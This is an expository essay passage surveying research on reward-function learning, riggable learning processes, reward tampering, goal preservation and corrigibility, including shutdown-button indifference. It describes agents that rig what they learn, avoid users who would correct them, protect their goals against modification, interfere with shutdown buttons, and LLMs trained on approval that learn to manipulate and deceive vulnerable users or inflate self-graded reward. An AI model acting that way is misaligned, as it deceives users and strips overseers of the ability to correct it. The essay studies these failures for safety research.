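Assistants built on large language models have to decide whether to seek a lesson, because people often give them ambiguous requests. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of deciding when to ask and when to act. The paper's own method, REVOIR, treats the user's intention as a hidden fact, like the owner's location, and keeps a short list of weighted guesses about it. To evaluate a question, it picks a guess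 from the list, simulates the user's answer, updates the weights, and estimates the reward of acting on them. It asks only if the expected reward, minus a penalty for the burden on the user, is higher than that of acting at once. REVOIR applies Dewey's correction one question ahead because, according to the paper, exact planning over the whole conversation is intractable.

They also give a short proof that a free answer can't make the expected result worse, provided the same actions are available before and after it. The best expected score available is a convex function of the agent's beliefs, so by Jensen's inequality its average over the possible answers is at least its value at the present belief. For the drone, the average is 0.8 and the value at the present belief is 0.5.

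In one set of tests, the assistant answered ambiguous questions. The main comparison was with ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between written reasoning and actions without explicitly weighing what an answer would be worth. ReAct assistants seldom asked for clarification, and their answers were less correct than REVOIR's. GPT-5.4-mini, a reasoning model, made very few requests for clarification at any reasoning setting above "low", and its answers improved little and unevenly when it was given more room to think. The paper suggests that the model spent the extra effort composing a better answer rather than considering whether to ask.

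This resembles the drone's indifference to finding out, but it doesn't establish that these assistants use V_a. They have no explicit probabilities over reward functions, and a model may fail to ask questions for other reasons, such as habits from its training. The experiments also didn't test whether any assistant would accept a loss to avoid an answer, which is the more troubling half of the drone's behaviour. A language model simulated the users, although human annotators agreed with the simulation about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases.

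The results are also evidence against the opposite policy of asking as much as possible. In a second set of tests, the assistant did household cooking tasks and had to respect users' unstated preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. When REVOIR had some users' preferences as examples, it satisfied 59% of preferences for those users and 56% for new ones, about 6 percentage points more than an assistant that always asked. A model that other researchers had trained specifically to ask useful questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR.

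An agent can become less uncertain without gaining anything from it. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues changed REVOIR to choose clarifying questions by how much they would reduce uncertainty about the user's intention, it answered the ambiguous questions about as accurately but asked the user noticeably more questions. A text that is right 60% of the time would leave the drone less uncertain about its owner's location, but the text is worth nothing because the drone would fly home either way.

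An agent can also learn what the user wants by acting and being corrected. In one version of the question-answering tests, the user could correct a wrong answer afterwards, and with a small model REVOIR then made fewer requests and needed fewer clarifications in total, counting the corrections. If its owner could redirect it, the drone could similarly fly home first and go on to the office when necessary. This would earn 0.8 on average, minus half the penalty for the detour, because the drone would need the detour only half the time. If asking reduced the reward by more than half that penalty, the drone should set off for home without asking and let the owner correct it.

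## Consistent value functions that still learn badly

V_f and V_a can both make an agent want its later self to act differently. The other two value functions in the template, V and V_v, never do. An agent that uses either of these carries out the plan it first thought best and would give up nothing to restrict its later choices. But on the household robot's grid, both lead to plans that no owner would want.

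### Changing the goal to suit the job

The volatile value function, V_v, scores each step's reward using the agent's beliefs at that step. On the robot's original grid, one of the best plans under V_v is E, E, W, W, N, S, W, E, S, S. The robot pulls the Cook lever and cooks the pizzas while certain of the cooking reward. Then it pulls the Wash lever, cleans up the mud while certain of the washing reward, and stops. It gets full credit for both jobs and loses 1/20 for each of nine steps, so the plan scores 1.5 − 9/20 = 1.05.

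The robot could not earn that much under either reward function. The most it can earn is 0.95 under the cooking reward and 0.45 under the washing reward. V_v is higher because it adds the value of pizzas under one reward function to the value of mud under the other. If the robot skipped the Wash lever and cleaned up the mud first, at even odds, it would score 0.90. Going to the lever takes two steps, which lowers the score by 0.10, but it raises the credit for the mud by 0.25.

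The robot can also do the jobs in the opposite order (W, E, S, N, E, E, W, W, N, N) for the same 1.05. It ends the first plan certain that it should wash and the second certain that it should cook. Under the reward function the robot believes at the end of each plan, the first earns 0.05 and the second 0.55, but V_v is the same for both. If the levers are unrelated to what the owner wants, and the owner is equally likely to want either job, each plan earns 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.30 on average, half of what the robot would earn by doing both jobs and ignoring the levers.

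V_v is consistent because, for any history h_i, the following average is one fixed number:

R̄(h_i) = sum over R of ρ(R | h_i) × R(h_i)

V_v is the sum of these numbers, so it is the ordinary value function for the reward function R̄. Each number is fixed at its own step, so the agent can forget past reward without changing its choices. The problem is that R̄ is highest when the agent believes in whichever reward function is easiest to satisfy at that moment.

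### A plan that loses under every reward function

The full-history value function, V, uses only the final belief, so the robot can't gain by switching back and forth. Its best plan is N, S, E, E, E, in which it cooks, walks to the Cook lever and stops, rather than stopping as soon as it has cooked.

| Plan | Under the cooking reward | Under the washing reward | Score under V |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, N (cook, stop) | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.45 |
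| N, S, E, E, E (cook, pull Cook, stop) | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.80 |

The walk to the lever loses 0.15 whichever reward function is right. V is still higher for the longer plan, because the walk shifts the robot's belief from even odds to the reward function whose column has higher rewards.

*Reward function learning* also points out a practical difficulty. Q-learning, a standard method that updates an agent's estimates from each step's reward as it arrives, would record 1/2 for the pizzas, because the robot is still at even odds when it cooks them. Under V, the pizzas may turn out to be worth 1 or 0, so the robot can't score its first step until the episode ends.

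### What a learning process must not allow

Both failures depend on the levers, which let the robot choose what it will "learn". Armstrong and colleagues therefore put the restriction on the learning process ρ instead of changing V. Their definitions use the expected reward function at the end of a complete history:

e(h_m) = sum over R of ρ(R | h_m) × R

A learning process is unriggable if, for every history h_n, the following average is the same for every policy π:

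sum over h_m of P(h_m | h_n, π) × e(h_m)

When there are two different candidate rewards, such as one for cooking and one for washing, a learning process is unriggable if the agent's actions can't change the probability it expects to give each candidate at the end, and riggable if they can.

The stronger property concerns where the reward function comes from. Call an environment μ a rule that gives the probability of each observation after any history and action. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, but it has a prior, meaning a starting probability for each one. A learning process is uninfluenceable if there is a rule η, giving probabilities over reward functions for each environment, such that for every R and every h_m:

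ρ(R | h_m) = sum over μ of η(R | μ) × P(μ | h_m)

In an uninfluenceable process, the environment determines the reward function, or at least its probabilities, and the history matters only as evidence about the environment. Every such process is unriggable, because an agent that updates by Bayes' rule can't expect its evidence to shift its beliefs in a direction it chooses. Whatever the agent does, its later probability for each environment, averaged over everything it might see, equals its current one.

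### A child asks for career advice

Armstrong and colleagues repeatedly use the example of a child who asks one parent what career to pursue and adopts the answer, which is either "banker" or "doctor". Success comes more easily in banking, so the banker reward gives 10 and the doctor reward gives 1, whichever parent the child asks. All three versions of the example have the same learning process and differ only in the child's prior.

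In the first version, the child knows that the parents agree and considers each answer equally likely. The process is uninfluenceable because there is a fact about what the parents think, and asking either of them reveals it.

In the second example, the child thinks all four combinations of answers are equally likely. The process is unriggable because each parent is equally likely to give either answer, but it is influenceable. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who asks the mother becomes certain of the banker reward, so η would have to assign that reward to every environment in which she says "banker", including this one. A child who asks the father becomes certain of the doctor reward, so η would also have to assign the doctor reward to this environment, and it can't assign both.

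In the third version, the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The process is now riggable, because the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask.

Suppose asking the mother also lowers the reward by 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 the child would get from the father's answer. Yet asking the father would have given 10 instead of 9 under the banker reward, and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor reward. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. It happens when, under every candidate reward function, every possible outcome of the chosen policy is worse than every possible outcome of some other policy. The robot's walk to the Cook lever is another example.

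If the learning process is unriggable, an agent that maximises V never does this. For each reward function R, pick a number g(R) that is below every outcome of the better policy and above every outcome of the worse one. The better policy then scores above the average of the g(R), weighted by the final probabilities, and the worse policy scores below it. Neither policy can shift the expected final probabilities, so this average is the same for both, and V ranks the better policy higher.

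A riggable process doesn't always lead to a sacrifice. But Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process will lead to one after some relabelling, which replaces the reward functions with others and leaves the pattern of learning unchanged.

Whether a learning process is unriggable also depends on what the agent knows, as *Reward function learning* shows with a robot that can ask an adult or an infant. In the second version, the process also becomes riggable, without any change to its rules, if the child overhears that the mother is going to say "banker". Asking her is then worth 10, while asking the father is still worth only 5.5.

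### Choosing to lose at chess

An unriggable process can still go completely wrong. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black. Normally, its reward function rewards a win by the side it plays. Before the flip, however, the agent can invert the reward so that it is rewarded when the other side wins. Each reward function has probability 1/2 whether or not the agent does this, so the process is unriggable. The agent inverts the reward because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

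The formula for V − V_a in the previous section helps to explain this. Unriggability makes its second sum zero but doesn't limit the first, which is the covariance between belief and reward. If the chess player would win half its games by trying, never draws and can always lose on purpose, inverting raises its score from 1/2 to 1, and the whole gain is covariance. The sandwich drone's gain from obeying a truthful text was also all covariance, so an unriggable process rewards this kind of cheating in the same way as honest learning.

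This limits what one can conclude from Armstrong and colleagues' main theorem. For any unriggable process, they construct an uninfluenceable one that gives the agent the same predictions about its observations and the same expected reward function after every complete history. The agent therefore scores every policy the same way under both processes. The construction may need a larger set of environments, but the set of all deterministic environments, in which a given sequence of actions always brings the same observations, is always large enough.

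The facts that the agent is then supposedly learning can be bizarre. For the child who thinks all four combinations equally likely, one solution assigns these rewards:

| Parents' answers | Reward function assigned |
|---|---|
| Both banker | 3/2 × banker − 1/2 × doctor |
| Both doctor | 3/2 × doctor − 1/2 × banker |
| One of each | 1/2 × banker + 1/2 × doctor |

If the mother says "banker", the first and third rows are equally likely, and their average equals the banker reward. But when both parents favour banking, this solution counts success as a doctor against the child, which neither parent suggested. In a variant, the parents write down their answers beforehand and reveal both after the child has chosen whom to ask. The construction then needs sixteen environments, twelve of which are impossible because the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. The theorem also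 applies to the chess player, so an agent that behaves as if it is learning a fact may still learn the wrong one.

### Pointless questions and avoided ones

Armstrong and colleagues also turned the career example into a small simulation. The agent moves on a grid of twelve squares, with the father one step west of its starting square and the mother two steps east. A pile of money to the north is worth 10 under the banker reward, and a stethoscope to the south is worth 1 under the doctor reward. The agent loses 0.1 each turn, and the episode ends when it takes either object or walks into a wall. It gives the two rewards even odds until it visits a parent, and the first parent it visits settles its belief.

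Armstrong and colleagues trained two agents by Q-learning for each of four priors, with 1,000 runs per set-up. The standard agent believes whichever parent it asks first. The counterfactual agent counts only what the mother would say if asked, whether or not it asks her. They took the mother's answer as correct, so the true reward in the table is based on that answer.

| What the agent knows beforehand | What the standard agent does | Its own score | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
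|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father, follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent knows what the mother will say, but its belief changes only when it hears her, so it still walks over to ask. In the second, it knows that either parent would tell it to be a doctor, and it avoids them both because the money keeps half its value as long as nobody tells it. When all four combinations are equally likely, it asks the father only because he is closer. Half the time the mother would have disagreed with him, and the agent then earns no reward and loses 0.3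 for its three turns.

Q-learning works here, despite the difficulty with V on the robot's grid, because the episode ends as soon as the agent takes the money or the stethoscope. The belief it holds when it earns the reward is therefore also its final belief, so V and V_v are equal, and the experiment can't distinguish the faults of one from those of the other. It does show that an ordinary learning algorithm finds these policies by trial and error, without anyone programming it to manipulate its parents.

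### When three of the value functions agree

If no policy can shift the expected belief, much of the difference between the four value functions disappears. Suppose that for every history h_i, every reward function R and every policy π:

E[ρ(R | h_m) | h_i, π] = ρ(R | h_i)

The present probability is then always the average of the probabilities the agent might end with. Take one reward function R and one future step i, so that i > n. Its contribution to V is the expected value of ρ(R | h_m) × R(h_i). Once the agent reaches h_i, the number R(h_i) is fixed, so one can first average ρ(R | h_m) over everything that might follow h_i:

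E[ρ(R | h_m) × R(h_i) | h_n, π] = E[ρ(R | h_i) × R(h_i) | h_n, π]

The right-hand side is the contribution of the same step to V_v, so V and V_v agree about the future. For steps already taken, R(h_i) is fixed, and the expected final probability of R is ρ(R | h_n) under any policy. This leaves one difference:

V − V_v = sum over R, and over i from 1 to n, of (ρ(R | h_n) − ρ(R | h_i)) × R(h_i)

The policy doesn't affect this difference. It also doesn't affect the past reward that V_f leaves out, because it can no longer shift the expected belief. All three value functions therefore rank the available policies identically at every history, so V_f is now consistent and an agent maximizing V_v no longer gains from switching beliefs. Q-learning becomes suitable for all three. *Reward function learning* compares V with V_v.

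The condition does not fix V_a, because the covariance in V − V_a remains and depends on the policy. The drone's text was honest and its expected belief did not change, yet obedience still scored too low under V_a.

The robot's grid can meet the condition if the owner takes the place of the levers. In *Reward function learning*, the owner stands where the Cook lever was and tells the robot which job to do, with even odds on each answer. Suppose the robot cooks first and then goes to ask. Under V_v, the pizzas are worth 1/2 for certain. Under V, they will be worth 1 or nothing with equal chances, which also averages 1/2. If the robot then stops, the plan scores 0.3 under both, well below the 0.8 that the same moves scored under V when they led to a lever.

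On this grid, doing both jobs without asking earns the robot 0.6, which is more than it earns by asking first, the plan the essay calls best. Asking and then doing the right job earns 0.75 or 0.25, an average of 0.5. Asking would save the robot the two steps that the unwanted job takes, but the trip to the owner and back takes four. Asking becomes worthwhile if the robot can do only one job, because cooking without asking then earns 0.45.

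### Learning a fixed reward directly

One way to make the learning process uninfluenceable is to treat the right reward function as a hidden fact and everything the user does as evidence about it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call this direct learning. The designer supplies a prior over reward functions and a likelihood, which gives the probability of each piece of evidence under each reward function, and the agent updates by Bayes' rule. The agent can't change the fact it is trying to learn. So if the evidence affects neither the world nor the reward and reveals nothing else useful, the agent's only reason to influence the evidence is to make it more informative.

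That motive is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues note that it could lead an agent to interrogate its user by force. They are more concerned about the likelihood, which the agent uses to infer the reward from evidence. The agent never observes the true reward, so it can't check whether it is reading the evidence correctly. Designers often assume that people act roughly rationally, choosing better options more often, but this assumption fails for evidence that the agent has tampered with.

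A wrong likelihood can bring rigging back. Suppose the robot can do only one job, and it can ask its owner either a neutral question or a leading one that the owner will always answer with "cook". The designer's likelihood treats every reply as truthful. If the robot also uses that likelihood to predict the reply, it expects "cook" half the time from either question, scores both at 0.5, and has no reason to prefer either. But suppose it predicts replies using what it has learned from experience about leading questions, and still updates its beliefs with the designer's likelihood. It then expects the leading question to make it certain of the cooking reward, scores that question at 0.75, and asks it. Half the time the owner wanted washing, so the true average is 0.25, less than the robot would have earned by cooking without asking.

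Even honest evidence is hard to interpret. In an assistance game, a person and a robot act together to achieve a goal that only the person knows. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) stresses that the robot's update after seeing an action depends on the person's entire policy, including what they would have done with other goals. A glance at the pizzas is strong evidence if the owner looks only when they want them cooked, but no evidence if the owner always looks. Researchers have made progress on handling the computation. *AssistanceZero* (2025) works with about 10^400 possible goals, where earlier studies had around ten or fewer. A larger list of goals makes it less likely that the right one is missing, but it doesn't correct a mistaken idea of how the person behaves.

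Another option is to change how people choose so that their choices fit the likelihood. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) infers a reward function from people's choices between pairs of behaviours, usually on the assumption that people favour the one with the larger total reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes experiments that trained participants to choose according to a particular model, and their choices came to match it closely. The aim was to change how participants expressed their preferences without changing their underlying reward function. However, the algorithm can't observe that function, so it can't confirm that the training left it unchanged.

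A wrong model also does harm when nobody is attempting manipulation. In RLHF, developers usually fit the reward model to outputs from an early version of the system, then train the system against it. If the reward model can't represent human judgments exactly, it fits those early outputs better than later ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) concludes that training may then fail to produce the best policy even with unlimited data. As with a riggable process, what the system learns depends on the policy that generated the data, but here no agent chose that policy to influence the result.

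### Learning what a safe policy would have revealed

The second construction can start from any learning process, even a riggable one. The designer picks a fixed policy, π_safe, and the agent tries to work out what it would have come to believe by following it:

η(R | μ) = sum over h_m of P(h_m | π_safe, μ) × ρ(R | h_m)

The right-hand side depends on the environment and on π_safe, but not on what the agent actually does, so the resulting process is uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now. This agent can write the reward itself. If it were instead told to maximise the reward that someone would have written had it never been switched on, it would gain nothing by writing its own, because its note is no evidence of what that person would have written.

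The counterfactual agent in the simulation was built this way, with a π_safe that walks straight to the mother. When it already knew she would say "banker", it went directly to the money because it didn't need to hear her say so.

This approach needs a good prediction of something that never happened, instead of a designer's likelihood. According to Everitt and colleagues, the agent can learn to make that prediction if the process that produces the user's feedback is stable and works the same way in the real and imagined worlds. Like direct learning, the method can require a lot of computation.

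The agent may also ignore a correction that its user actually gives. Suppose the owner sees the robot about to cook a pizza that is still in its box and tells it to stop. If the robot had followed a π_safe that only stands beside the owner and listens, it would not have tried to cook the pizza, and the owner would have said nothing about boxes. The robot could therefore correctly conclude that the correction is not part of the reward it is supposed to learn. A direct learner can make a similar mistake if its likelihood treats the owner's shout as uninformative.

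How well the agent learns then depends on the choice of π_safe. In a comment on *Reward function learning*, Armstrong suggests using a policy that learns without trying to maximise anything, and adds that the challenge is to define one. The essay also warns that an uninfluenceable process can still learn the wrong thing. Two examples are "ask the infant" and "find out what the adult wants and do the opposite".

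### Feedback from people who can be influenced

Direct learning assumes that the user's preferences exist before the agent asks about them. In the same discussion, Armstrong argues that asking a person a question has three effects: the machine learns about the person's preferences, the person learns about them too, and the person forms new ones. He thinks these effects can't be cleanly separated, because human preferences are too contradictory and incomplete to do without the third, which also makes manipulation possible. A commenter replies that a system could act on its best current guess and accept whatever changes people make, without trying to forecast them. That would remove the motive to steer people, but the system, like V_a, would assign no value to asking.

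Recent experiments with language models show how easily training can produce the third effect. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving properly with everyone else, which makes the problem hard to notice in general tests. This training resembles V_v because it rewards approval as the user gives it, including approval that the model has caused. The resemblance is loose, since these models have no explicit probabilities over reward functions.

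Real people can be influenced too. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), participants rated the best options lower and harmful ones higher after talking to manipulative AI agents. They rated these agents about as highly as the other agents for soundness and informativeness, so users' ratings of a system may not reveal the manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that current training on human feedback may reward models for manipulating users, but notes that evidence on the size of such effects is limited.

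A language model that grades its own work comes closer to the robot with its levers. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) compares models whose own grades set their reward with models whose grades don't affect it. In the first group, reward rose to nearly the maximum while accuracy stayed low, but the two remained correlated in the second group. The inflation therefore came from control over the reward, not from self-grading alone.

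It may be impossible to rule out all influence on users without making a system useless. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of what a system should optimise when it can change its user's reward function. Each either permits some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Armstrong and colleagues similarly expect that almost any process people can modify while it runs will be riggable.

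*Reward function learning* suggests accepting a little rigging in return for other benefits and trying to measure it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) also proposes allowing limited influence, with caps on how far a system may shift a person's preferences in a single step and in total over a period. The caps require a baseline for how the person would have changed anyway, which can vary with the setting. In some cases the baseline may be close to no intervention, but for a teaching system it may be the influence of a human tutor, who is supposed to change what a student wants to learn.

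## An agent whose reward function its user can change

The learning agents described so far weigh several candidate reward functions. A simpler agent has one reward function, stored as software that the user can overwrite. This agent is certain about its reward, but the user can still change its aim, and whether it cooperates with that change depends on how it plans.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues, in their 2021 paper on reward tampering, compare several such agents on a small grid. The agent moves rocks and diamonds by walking into them, and it can push them into a goal area. Two stored numbers, one for rocks and one for diamonds, determine the reward at each step:

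reward = (diamond number) × (diamonds in the goal area) + (rock number) × (rocks in the goal area)

The user wants diamonds, so the right numbers are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the stored numbers are reversed. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user resets both numbers to the right values. The agent can also walk around the user. It can flip either number between −1 and +1 by standing on that number's own square.

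Let R_i be the reward function stored at step i. After n steps, an agent that maximises its observed reward scores a possible future as follows:

sum from i = n + 1 to m of R_i(h_i)

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an alternative for software that can rewrite its own code. The agent scores the whole future by the function stored now:

sum from i = n + 1 to m of R_n(h_i)

This treats the stored function the way V_a treats the agent's present beliefs. The function currently stored determines how the agent scores possible futures, but not how it predicts them. A foreseeing agent predicts that its later selves will act on whatever function is stored by then. An ignoring agent plans as if its later selves will always act on the current function, even if the stored function changes.

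| Agent | Function that scores step i | Function it expects its self at step i to act on | Behaviour on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed-reward | R_i | R_i | Sets both numbers to +1, gathers rocks and diamonds |
| Foreseeing | R_n | R_i | Avoids the user, gathers rocks |
| Ignoring | R_n | R_n | Passes the user, gathers diamonds |

With one rock and one diamond in the goal area, the observed-reward agent receives 2 per step, although the rock and diamond cancel out under the user's intended function. Like an agent that uses V_v, it is consistent but still changes the goal to get more reward.

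The other two agents differ only in their predictions. The user stands on the direct route to the rocks and diamonds, and walking around the user takes two extra steps. Suppose the agent has time to bring one object to the goal area, and the object will stay there for 20 steps if the agent takes the direct route.

| Plan | Object gathered | Score by the function stored at the start | Score by the intended function |
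|---|---|---|---|
| Walk past the user | Diamond | −20 | 20 |
| Walk around the user | Rock | 18 | −18 |
| Stand still | None | 0 | 0 |

The foreseeing agent walks around the user, and would rather stand still for the whole episode than walk past. The ignoring agent walks past the user, expecting to gather a rock and earn 20. The user corrects the stored numbers on the way, so the agent gathers the diamond instead. In the terms of the opening section, the ignoring agent is naive and the foreseeing agent is sophisticated, and the user is better off with the naive one.

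The ignoring agent meets the user only because the user is in its way. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would gather rocks and never go to find out whether it should. A direct learner, which treats the right reward as a hidden fact, would visit the user first if it knew that the correction was trustworthy. If the correction comes late, the ignoring agent can also waste effort by pushing rocks into the goal area and then having to push them out again to make room for diamonds.

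Ignoring the change also has a drawback when the stored function is right. Suppose the numbers are correct from the start, but the direct route crosses a faulty square that flips both. The ignoring agent crosses it, gathers a rock and scores −20 by the intended function, while the foreseeing agent takes the detour and scores 18. With these figures, the ignoring agent does better on average whenever a change is more likely to be a correction than an accident. Everitt and colleagues similarly recommend choosing between the two agents based on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

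A designer might make this choice without noticing. According to the same paper, Q-learning may ignore changes to the reward function by default, because it assumes that the agent will next take the action that is best by its current estimates. Some versions of SARSA, a related method that learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may instead account for these changes.

### Why an agent protects its goal

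The foreseeing agent protects its utility function from modification. Omohundro (2007) predicted in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all advanced goal-seeking systems would do this. In a talk about the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books and meets an arsonist who could give it the goal of burning them. The agent judges this change by its current goal, so it sees a future spent burning books as a disaster. Shutdown is a similar case, because a chess robot can't play chess once someone has turned it off.

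The argument doesn't require the agent to be attached to its goal for its own sake. The agent only has to predict what a change would lead to and evaluate the prediction by its current goal. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved a version of this for an agent that chooses two things at every step, an action and the policy it will use from the next step on. If a policy π responds to the history h with the action a′ and the new policy π′, its value is:

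v(π, h) = u(h) + γ × v(π′, ha′)

Here u is the agent's utility function, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and ha′ is the history after the action. Under its policy, π*, the agent always picks the action and next policy with the highest value.

Hibbard's Proposition 4 is that π* never replaces itself. Suppose switching to another policy at h gave a strictly higher value than keeping π*. The value after an action is an average over the observations that might follow, so the other policy would have to do strictly better than π* after at least one of them. But after that observation, π* would again pick the best available action and next policy, so no other policy could do better, which contradicts the supposition.

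The proof assumes that the discount factor is constant, that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and that the agent switches policies only for a strict improvement. The second assumption fails on the rocks-and-diamonds grid, where the user can write to the program. The foreseeing agent has the same reason not to switch as Hibbard's agent, but it also has a reason to avoid the user, who can change its reward function.

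### What the comparison assumes

Omohundro's talk included three exceptions to his own argument, all of which arise because an agent has to store its utility function physically. They help explain the assumptions that Everitt and colleagues make about the stored reward function.

One assumption is that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read it, the agent may gain by changing it to influence them. Omohundro described an agent that gives itself a desire to retaliate even when doing so harms it, and reveals this to deter an opponent. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that alters its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. A function that takes up a lot of storage isn't fully private either, and Omohundro thought an agent might delete parts that it didn't expect to use.

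The reward must also be state-based, meaning it depends on the state of the world and not on which function is stored. Omohundro's counterexample was a utility function that measures how long the stored utility function will be zero. An agent best satisfies this function by overwriting it with zero. On the grid, a bonus for having the rock number at −1 would likewise give even the ignoring agent a reason to visit that number's square.

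The foreseeing agent needs one more condition, that the stored function carries no information about how the world works. Otherwise, the agent might alter the function to learn something useful from the user's reaction. The ignoring agent doesn't need this condition, because it plans as if its later selves will never look at the stored function.

Privacy is hard to guarantee in a physical machine. One proof in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) uses a similar condition: the physics of the agent's surroundings must be "blind" to which reward function its computing core contains. There are physical obstacles to perfect blindness, but according to the paper, designers can get close enough for practical purposes. The paper also gives an improved design that doesn't need the condition.

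### The same agents in 2016

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), five years before the paper on reward tampering, Everitt, Filan and colleagues compared three value functions that correspond closely to these agents, but judged them rather differently.

| Value function | Utility function that scores the future | Policy it expects to follow | Main risk named in 2016 | Agent on the grid |
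|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | Current or future | Caring only about survival | Observed-reward |
| Ignorant | The current one | Current | Damaging itself | Ignoring |
| Realistic | The current one | Future | Resisting modification | Foreseeing |

One example is a chess-playing program that types its moves into a text interface. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value.

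A hedonistic agent can do no better than to adopt a utility function that gives it full utility at every step (Theorem 14). Its discounted total is then 1/(1 − γ), the largest that any history can have, whatever moves it plays. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to enjoy its new utility function and becomes hard to stop.

The ignorant program faces a different danger because its value function gives the same score to any two policies that differ only in how they modify the agent (Theorem 15). It therefore assigns no loss to typing the command or damaging its own circuits, since it predicts that it will go on playing chess as before.

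The realistic program would not type the command, because it predicts that it would then play worse chess. According to Theorem 16, if the first policy is optimal by the realistic value function, then every policy the agent later adopts will choose actions that are optimal by the original utility function. The guarantee covers only the histories the agent actually reaches, so the replacement policy might behave badly in situations that never arise.

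Theorem 16 is stronger than Hibbard's result because it holds however the agent breaks ties, while Hibbard's relies on the agent keeping its policy when another is equally good. The difference matters because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, Hibbard's statement is also true of ignorant agents. Only his tie-breaking rule keeps an ignorant agent from modifying itself.

The 2016 paper concludes that the possibility of self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences and judges them by its current utility function. The foreseeing agent does both, yet it walks around the user to keep gathering rocks. Both results hold, because the 2016 paper measures performance by the agent's initial utility function and assumes that this function captures what the designers want. On the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the initial function is deliberately wrong. Foresight preserves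 the agent's initial goal, so whether it helps or harms the user depends on that goal.

The earlier paper considers only changes that the agent makes to itself, but it warns that a realistic agent will resist if its designers try to correct a badly specified utility function. It also warns that if learning works by overwriting the utility function, a realistic agent will want to modify itself to stop learning. So "harmless" is a poor description of foresight in any agent whose goal may need correcting.

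### Paying an agent not to mind

The ignoring agent accepts correction because it makes a false prediction. A designer could instead keep the agent's predictions correct and change its scoring, so that it expects to do equally well whether or not someone switches its goal. This is utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010 and later adapted to agents that select their own values.

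Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, analysed the idea for a shutdown button. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its programmers' attempts to correct it. In their model, the agent acts once, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. One utility function, U_N, covers normal operation, and another, U_S, rewards shutting down. The combined function should make the agent:

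- shut down if someone presses the button;
- do nothing to prevent a press;
- do nothing to cause one;
- build only subagents and successors that also obey the button;
- otherwise maximise U_N.

The obvious way to combine U_N and U_S is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. This fails unless the reward for shutting down is set carefully. Suppose the agent's task is worth 10, there is an even chance of a press, and shutting down after a press is worth c. Suppose also that the agent could interfere with the button to cut the chance of a press to 0.1, but doing so would lower the value of its task to 9. It interferes if 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c is more than 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c, which is true when c is below 7.75. If it could instead raise the chance of a press to 0.9, with the same drop in the task's value, it would do so when c is above 10.25. As that drop gets smaller, the safe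 range between these values shrinks until only c = 10 is left.

An agent would have to keep c at exactly the right value as its prospects change. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that wins the lottery and suddenly has much more to lose from a shutdown. Indifference therefore adds a correction term f, which depends on the agent's first action a:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

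If someone presses the button, the agent receives U_S + f(a), where f adds the utility it would have expected without a press and subtracts what it expects from U_S. Whether or not someone presses it, the agent's expected utility is E[U_N | no press, a], so it has no reason to do even slightly worse at its task to change the chance of a press. It also obeys a press, because f is then constant and the agent can only gain utility by increasing U_S.

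The same payment works on the rocks-and-diamonds grid if the corrected reward function replaces U_S. Suppose the user corrects the agent half the times it walks past. The agent expects 20 from a rock if it isn't corrected and 20 from a diamond, under the new function, if it is, so the payment f is 0. If the new function gave ten times as much reward per diamond, f would be −180. In both cases, walking past the user is worth 20 and walking around is worth 18, so the agent takes the direct route.

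Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, list three goals for these methods. One is such a seamless change of reward function. Another is to make rewards depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to change the event's probability. The third, which they call effective disbelief, is for the agent to behave as if an event could never happen. Utility indifference also has this effect. Soares and colleagues prove that, until their agent sees whether someone has pressed the button, it acts exactly like a U_N-maximiser that believes nobody will press it.

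### What the payment leaves out

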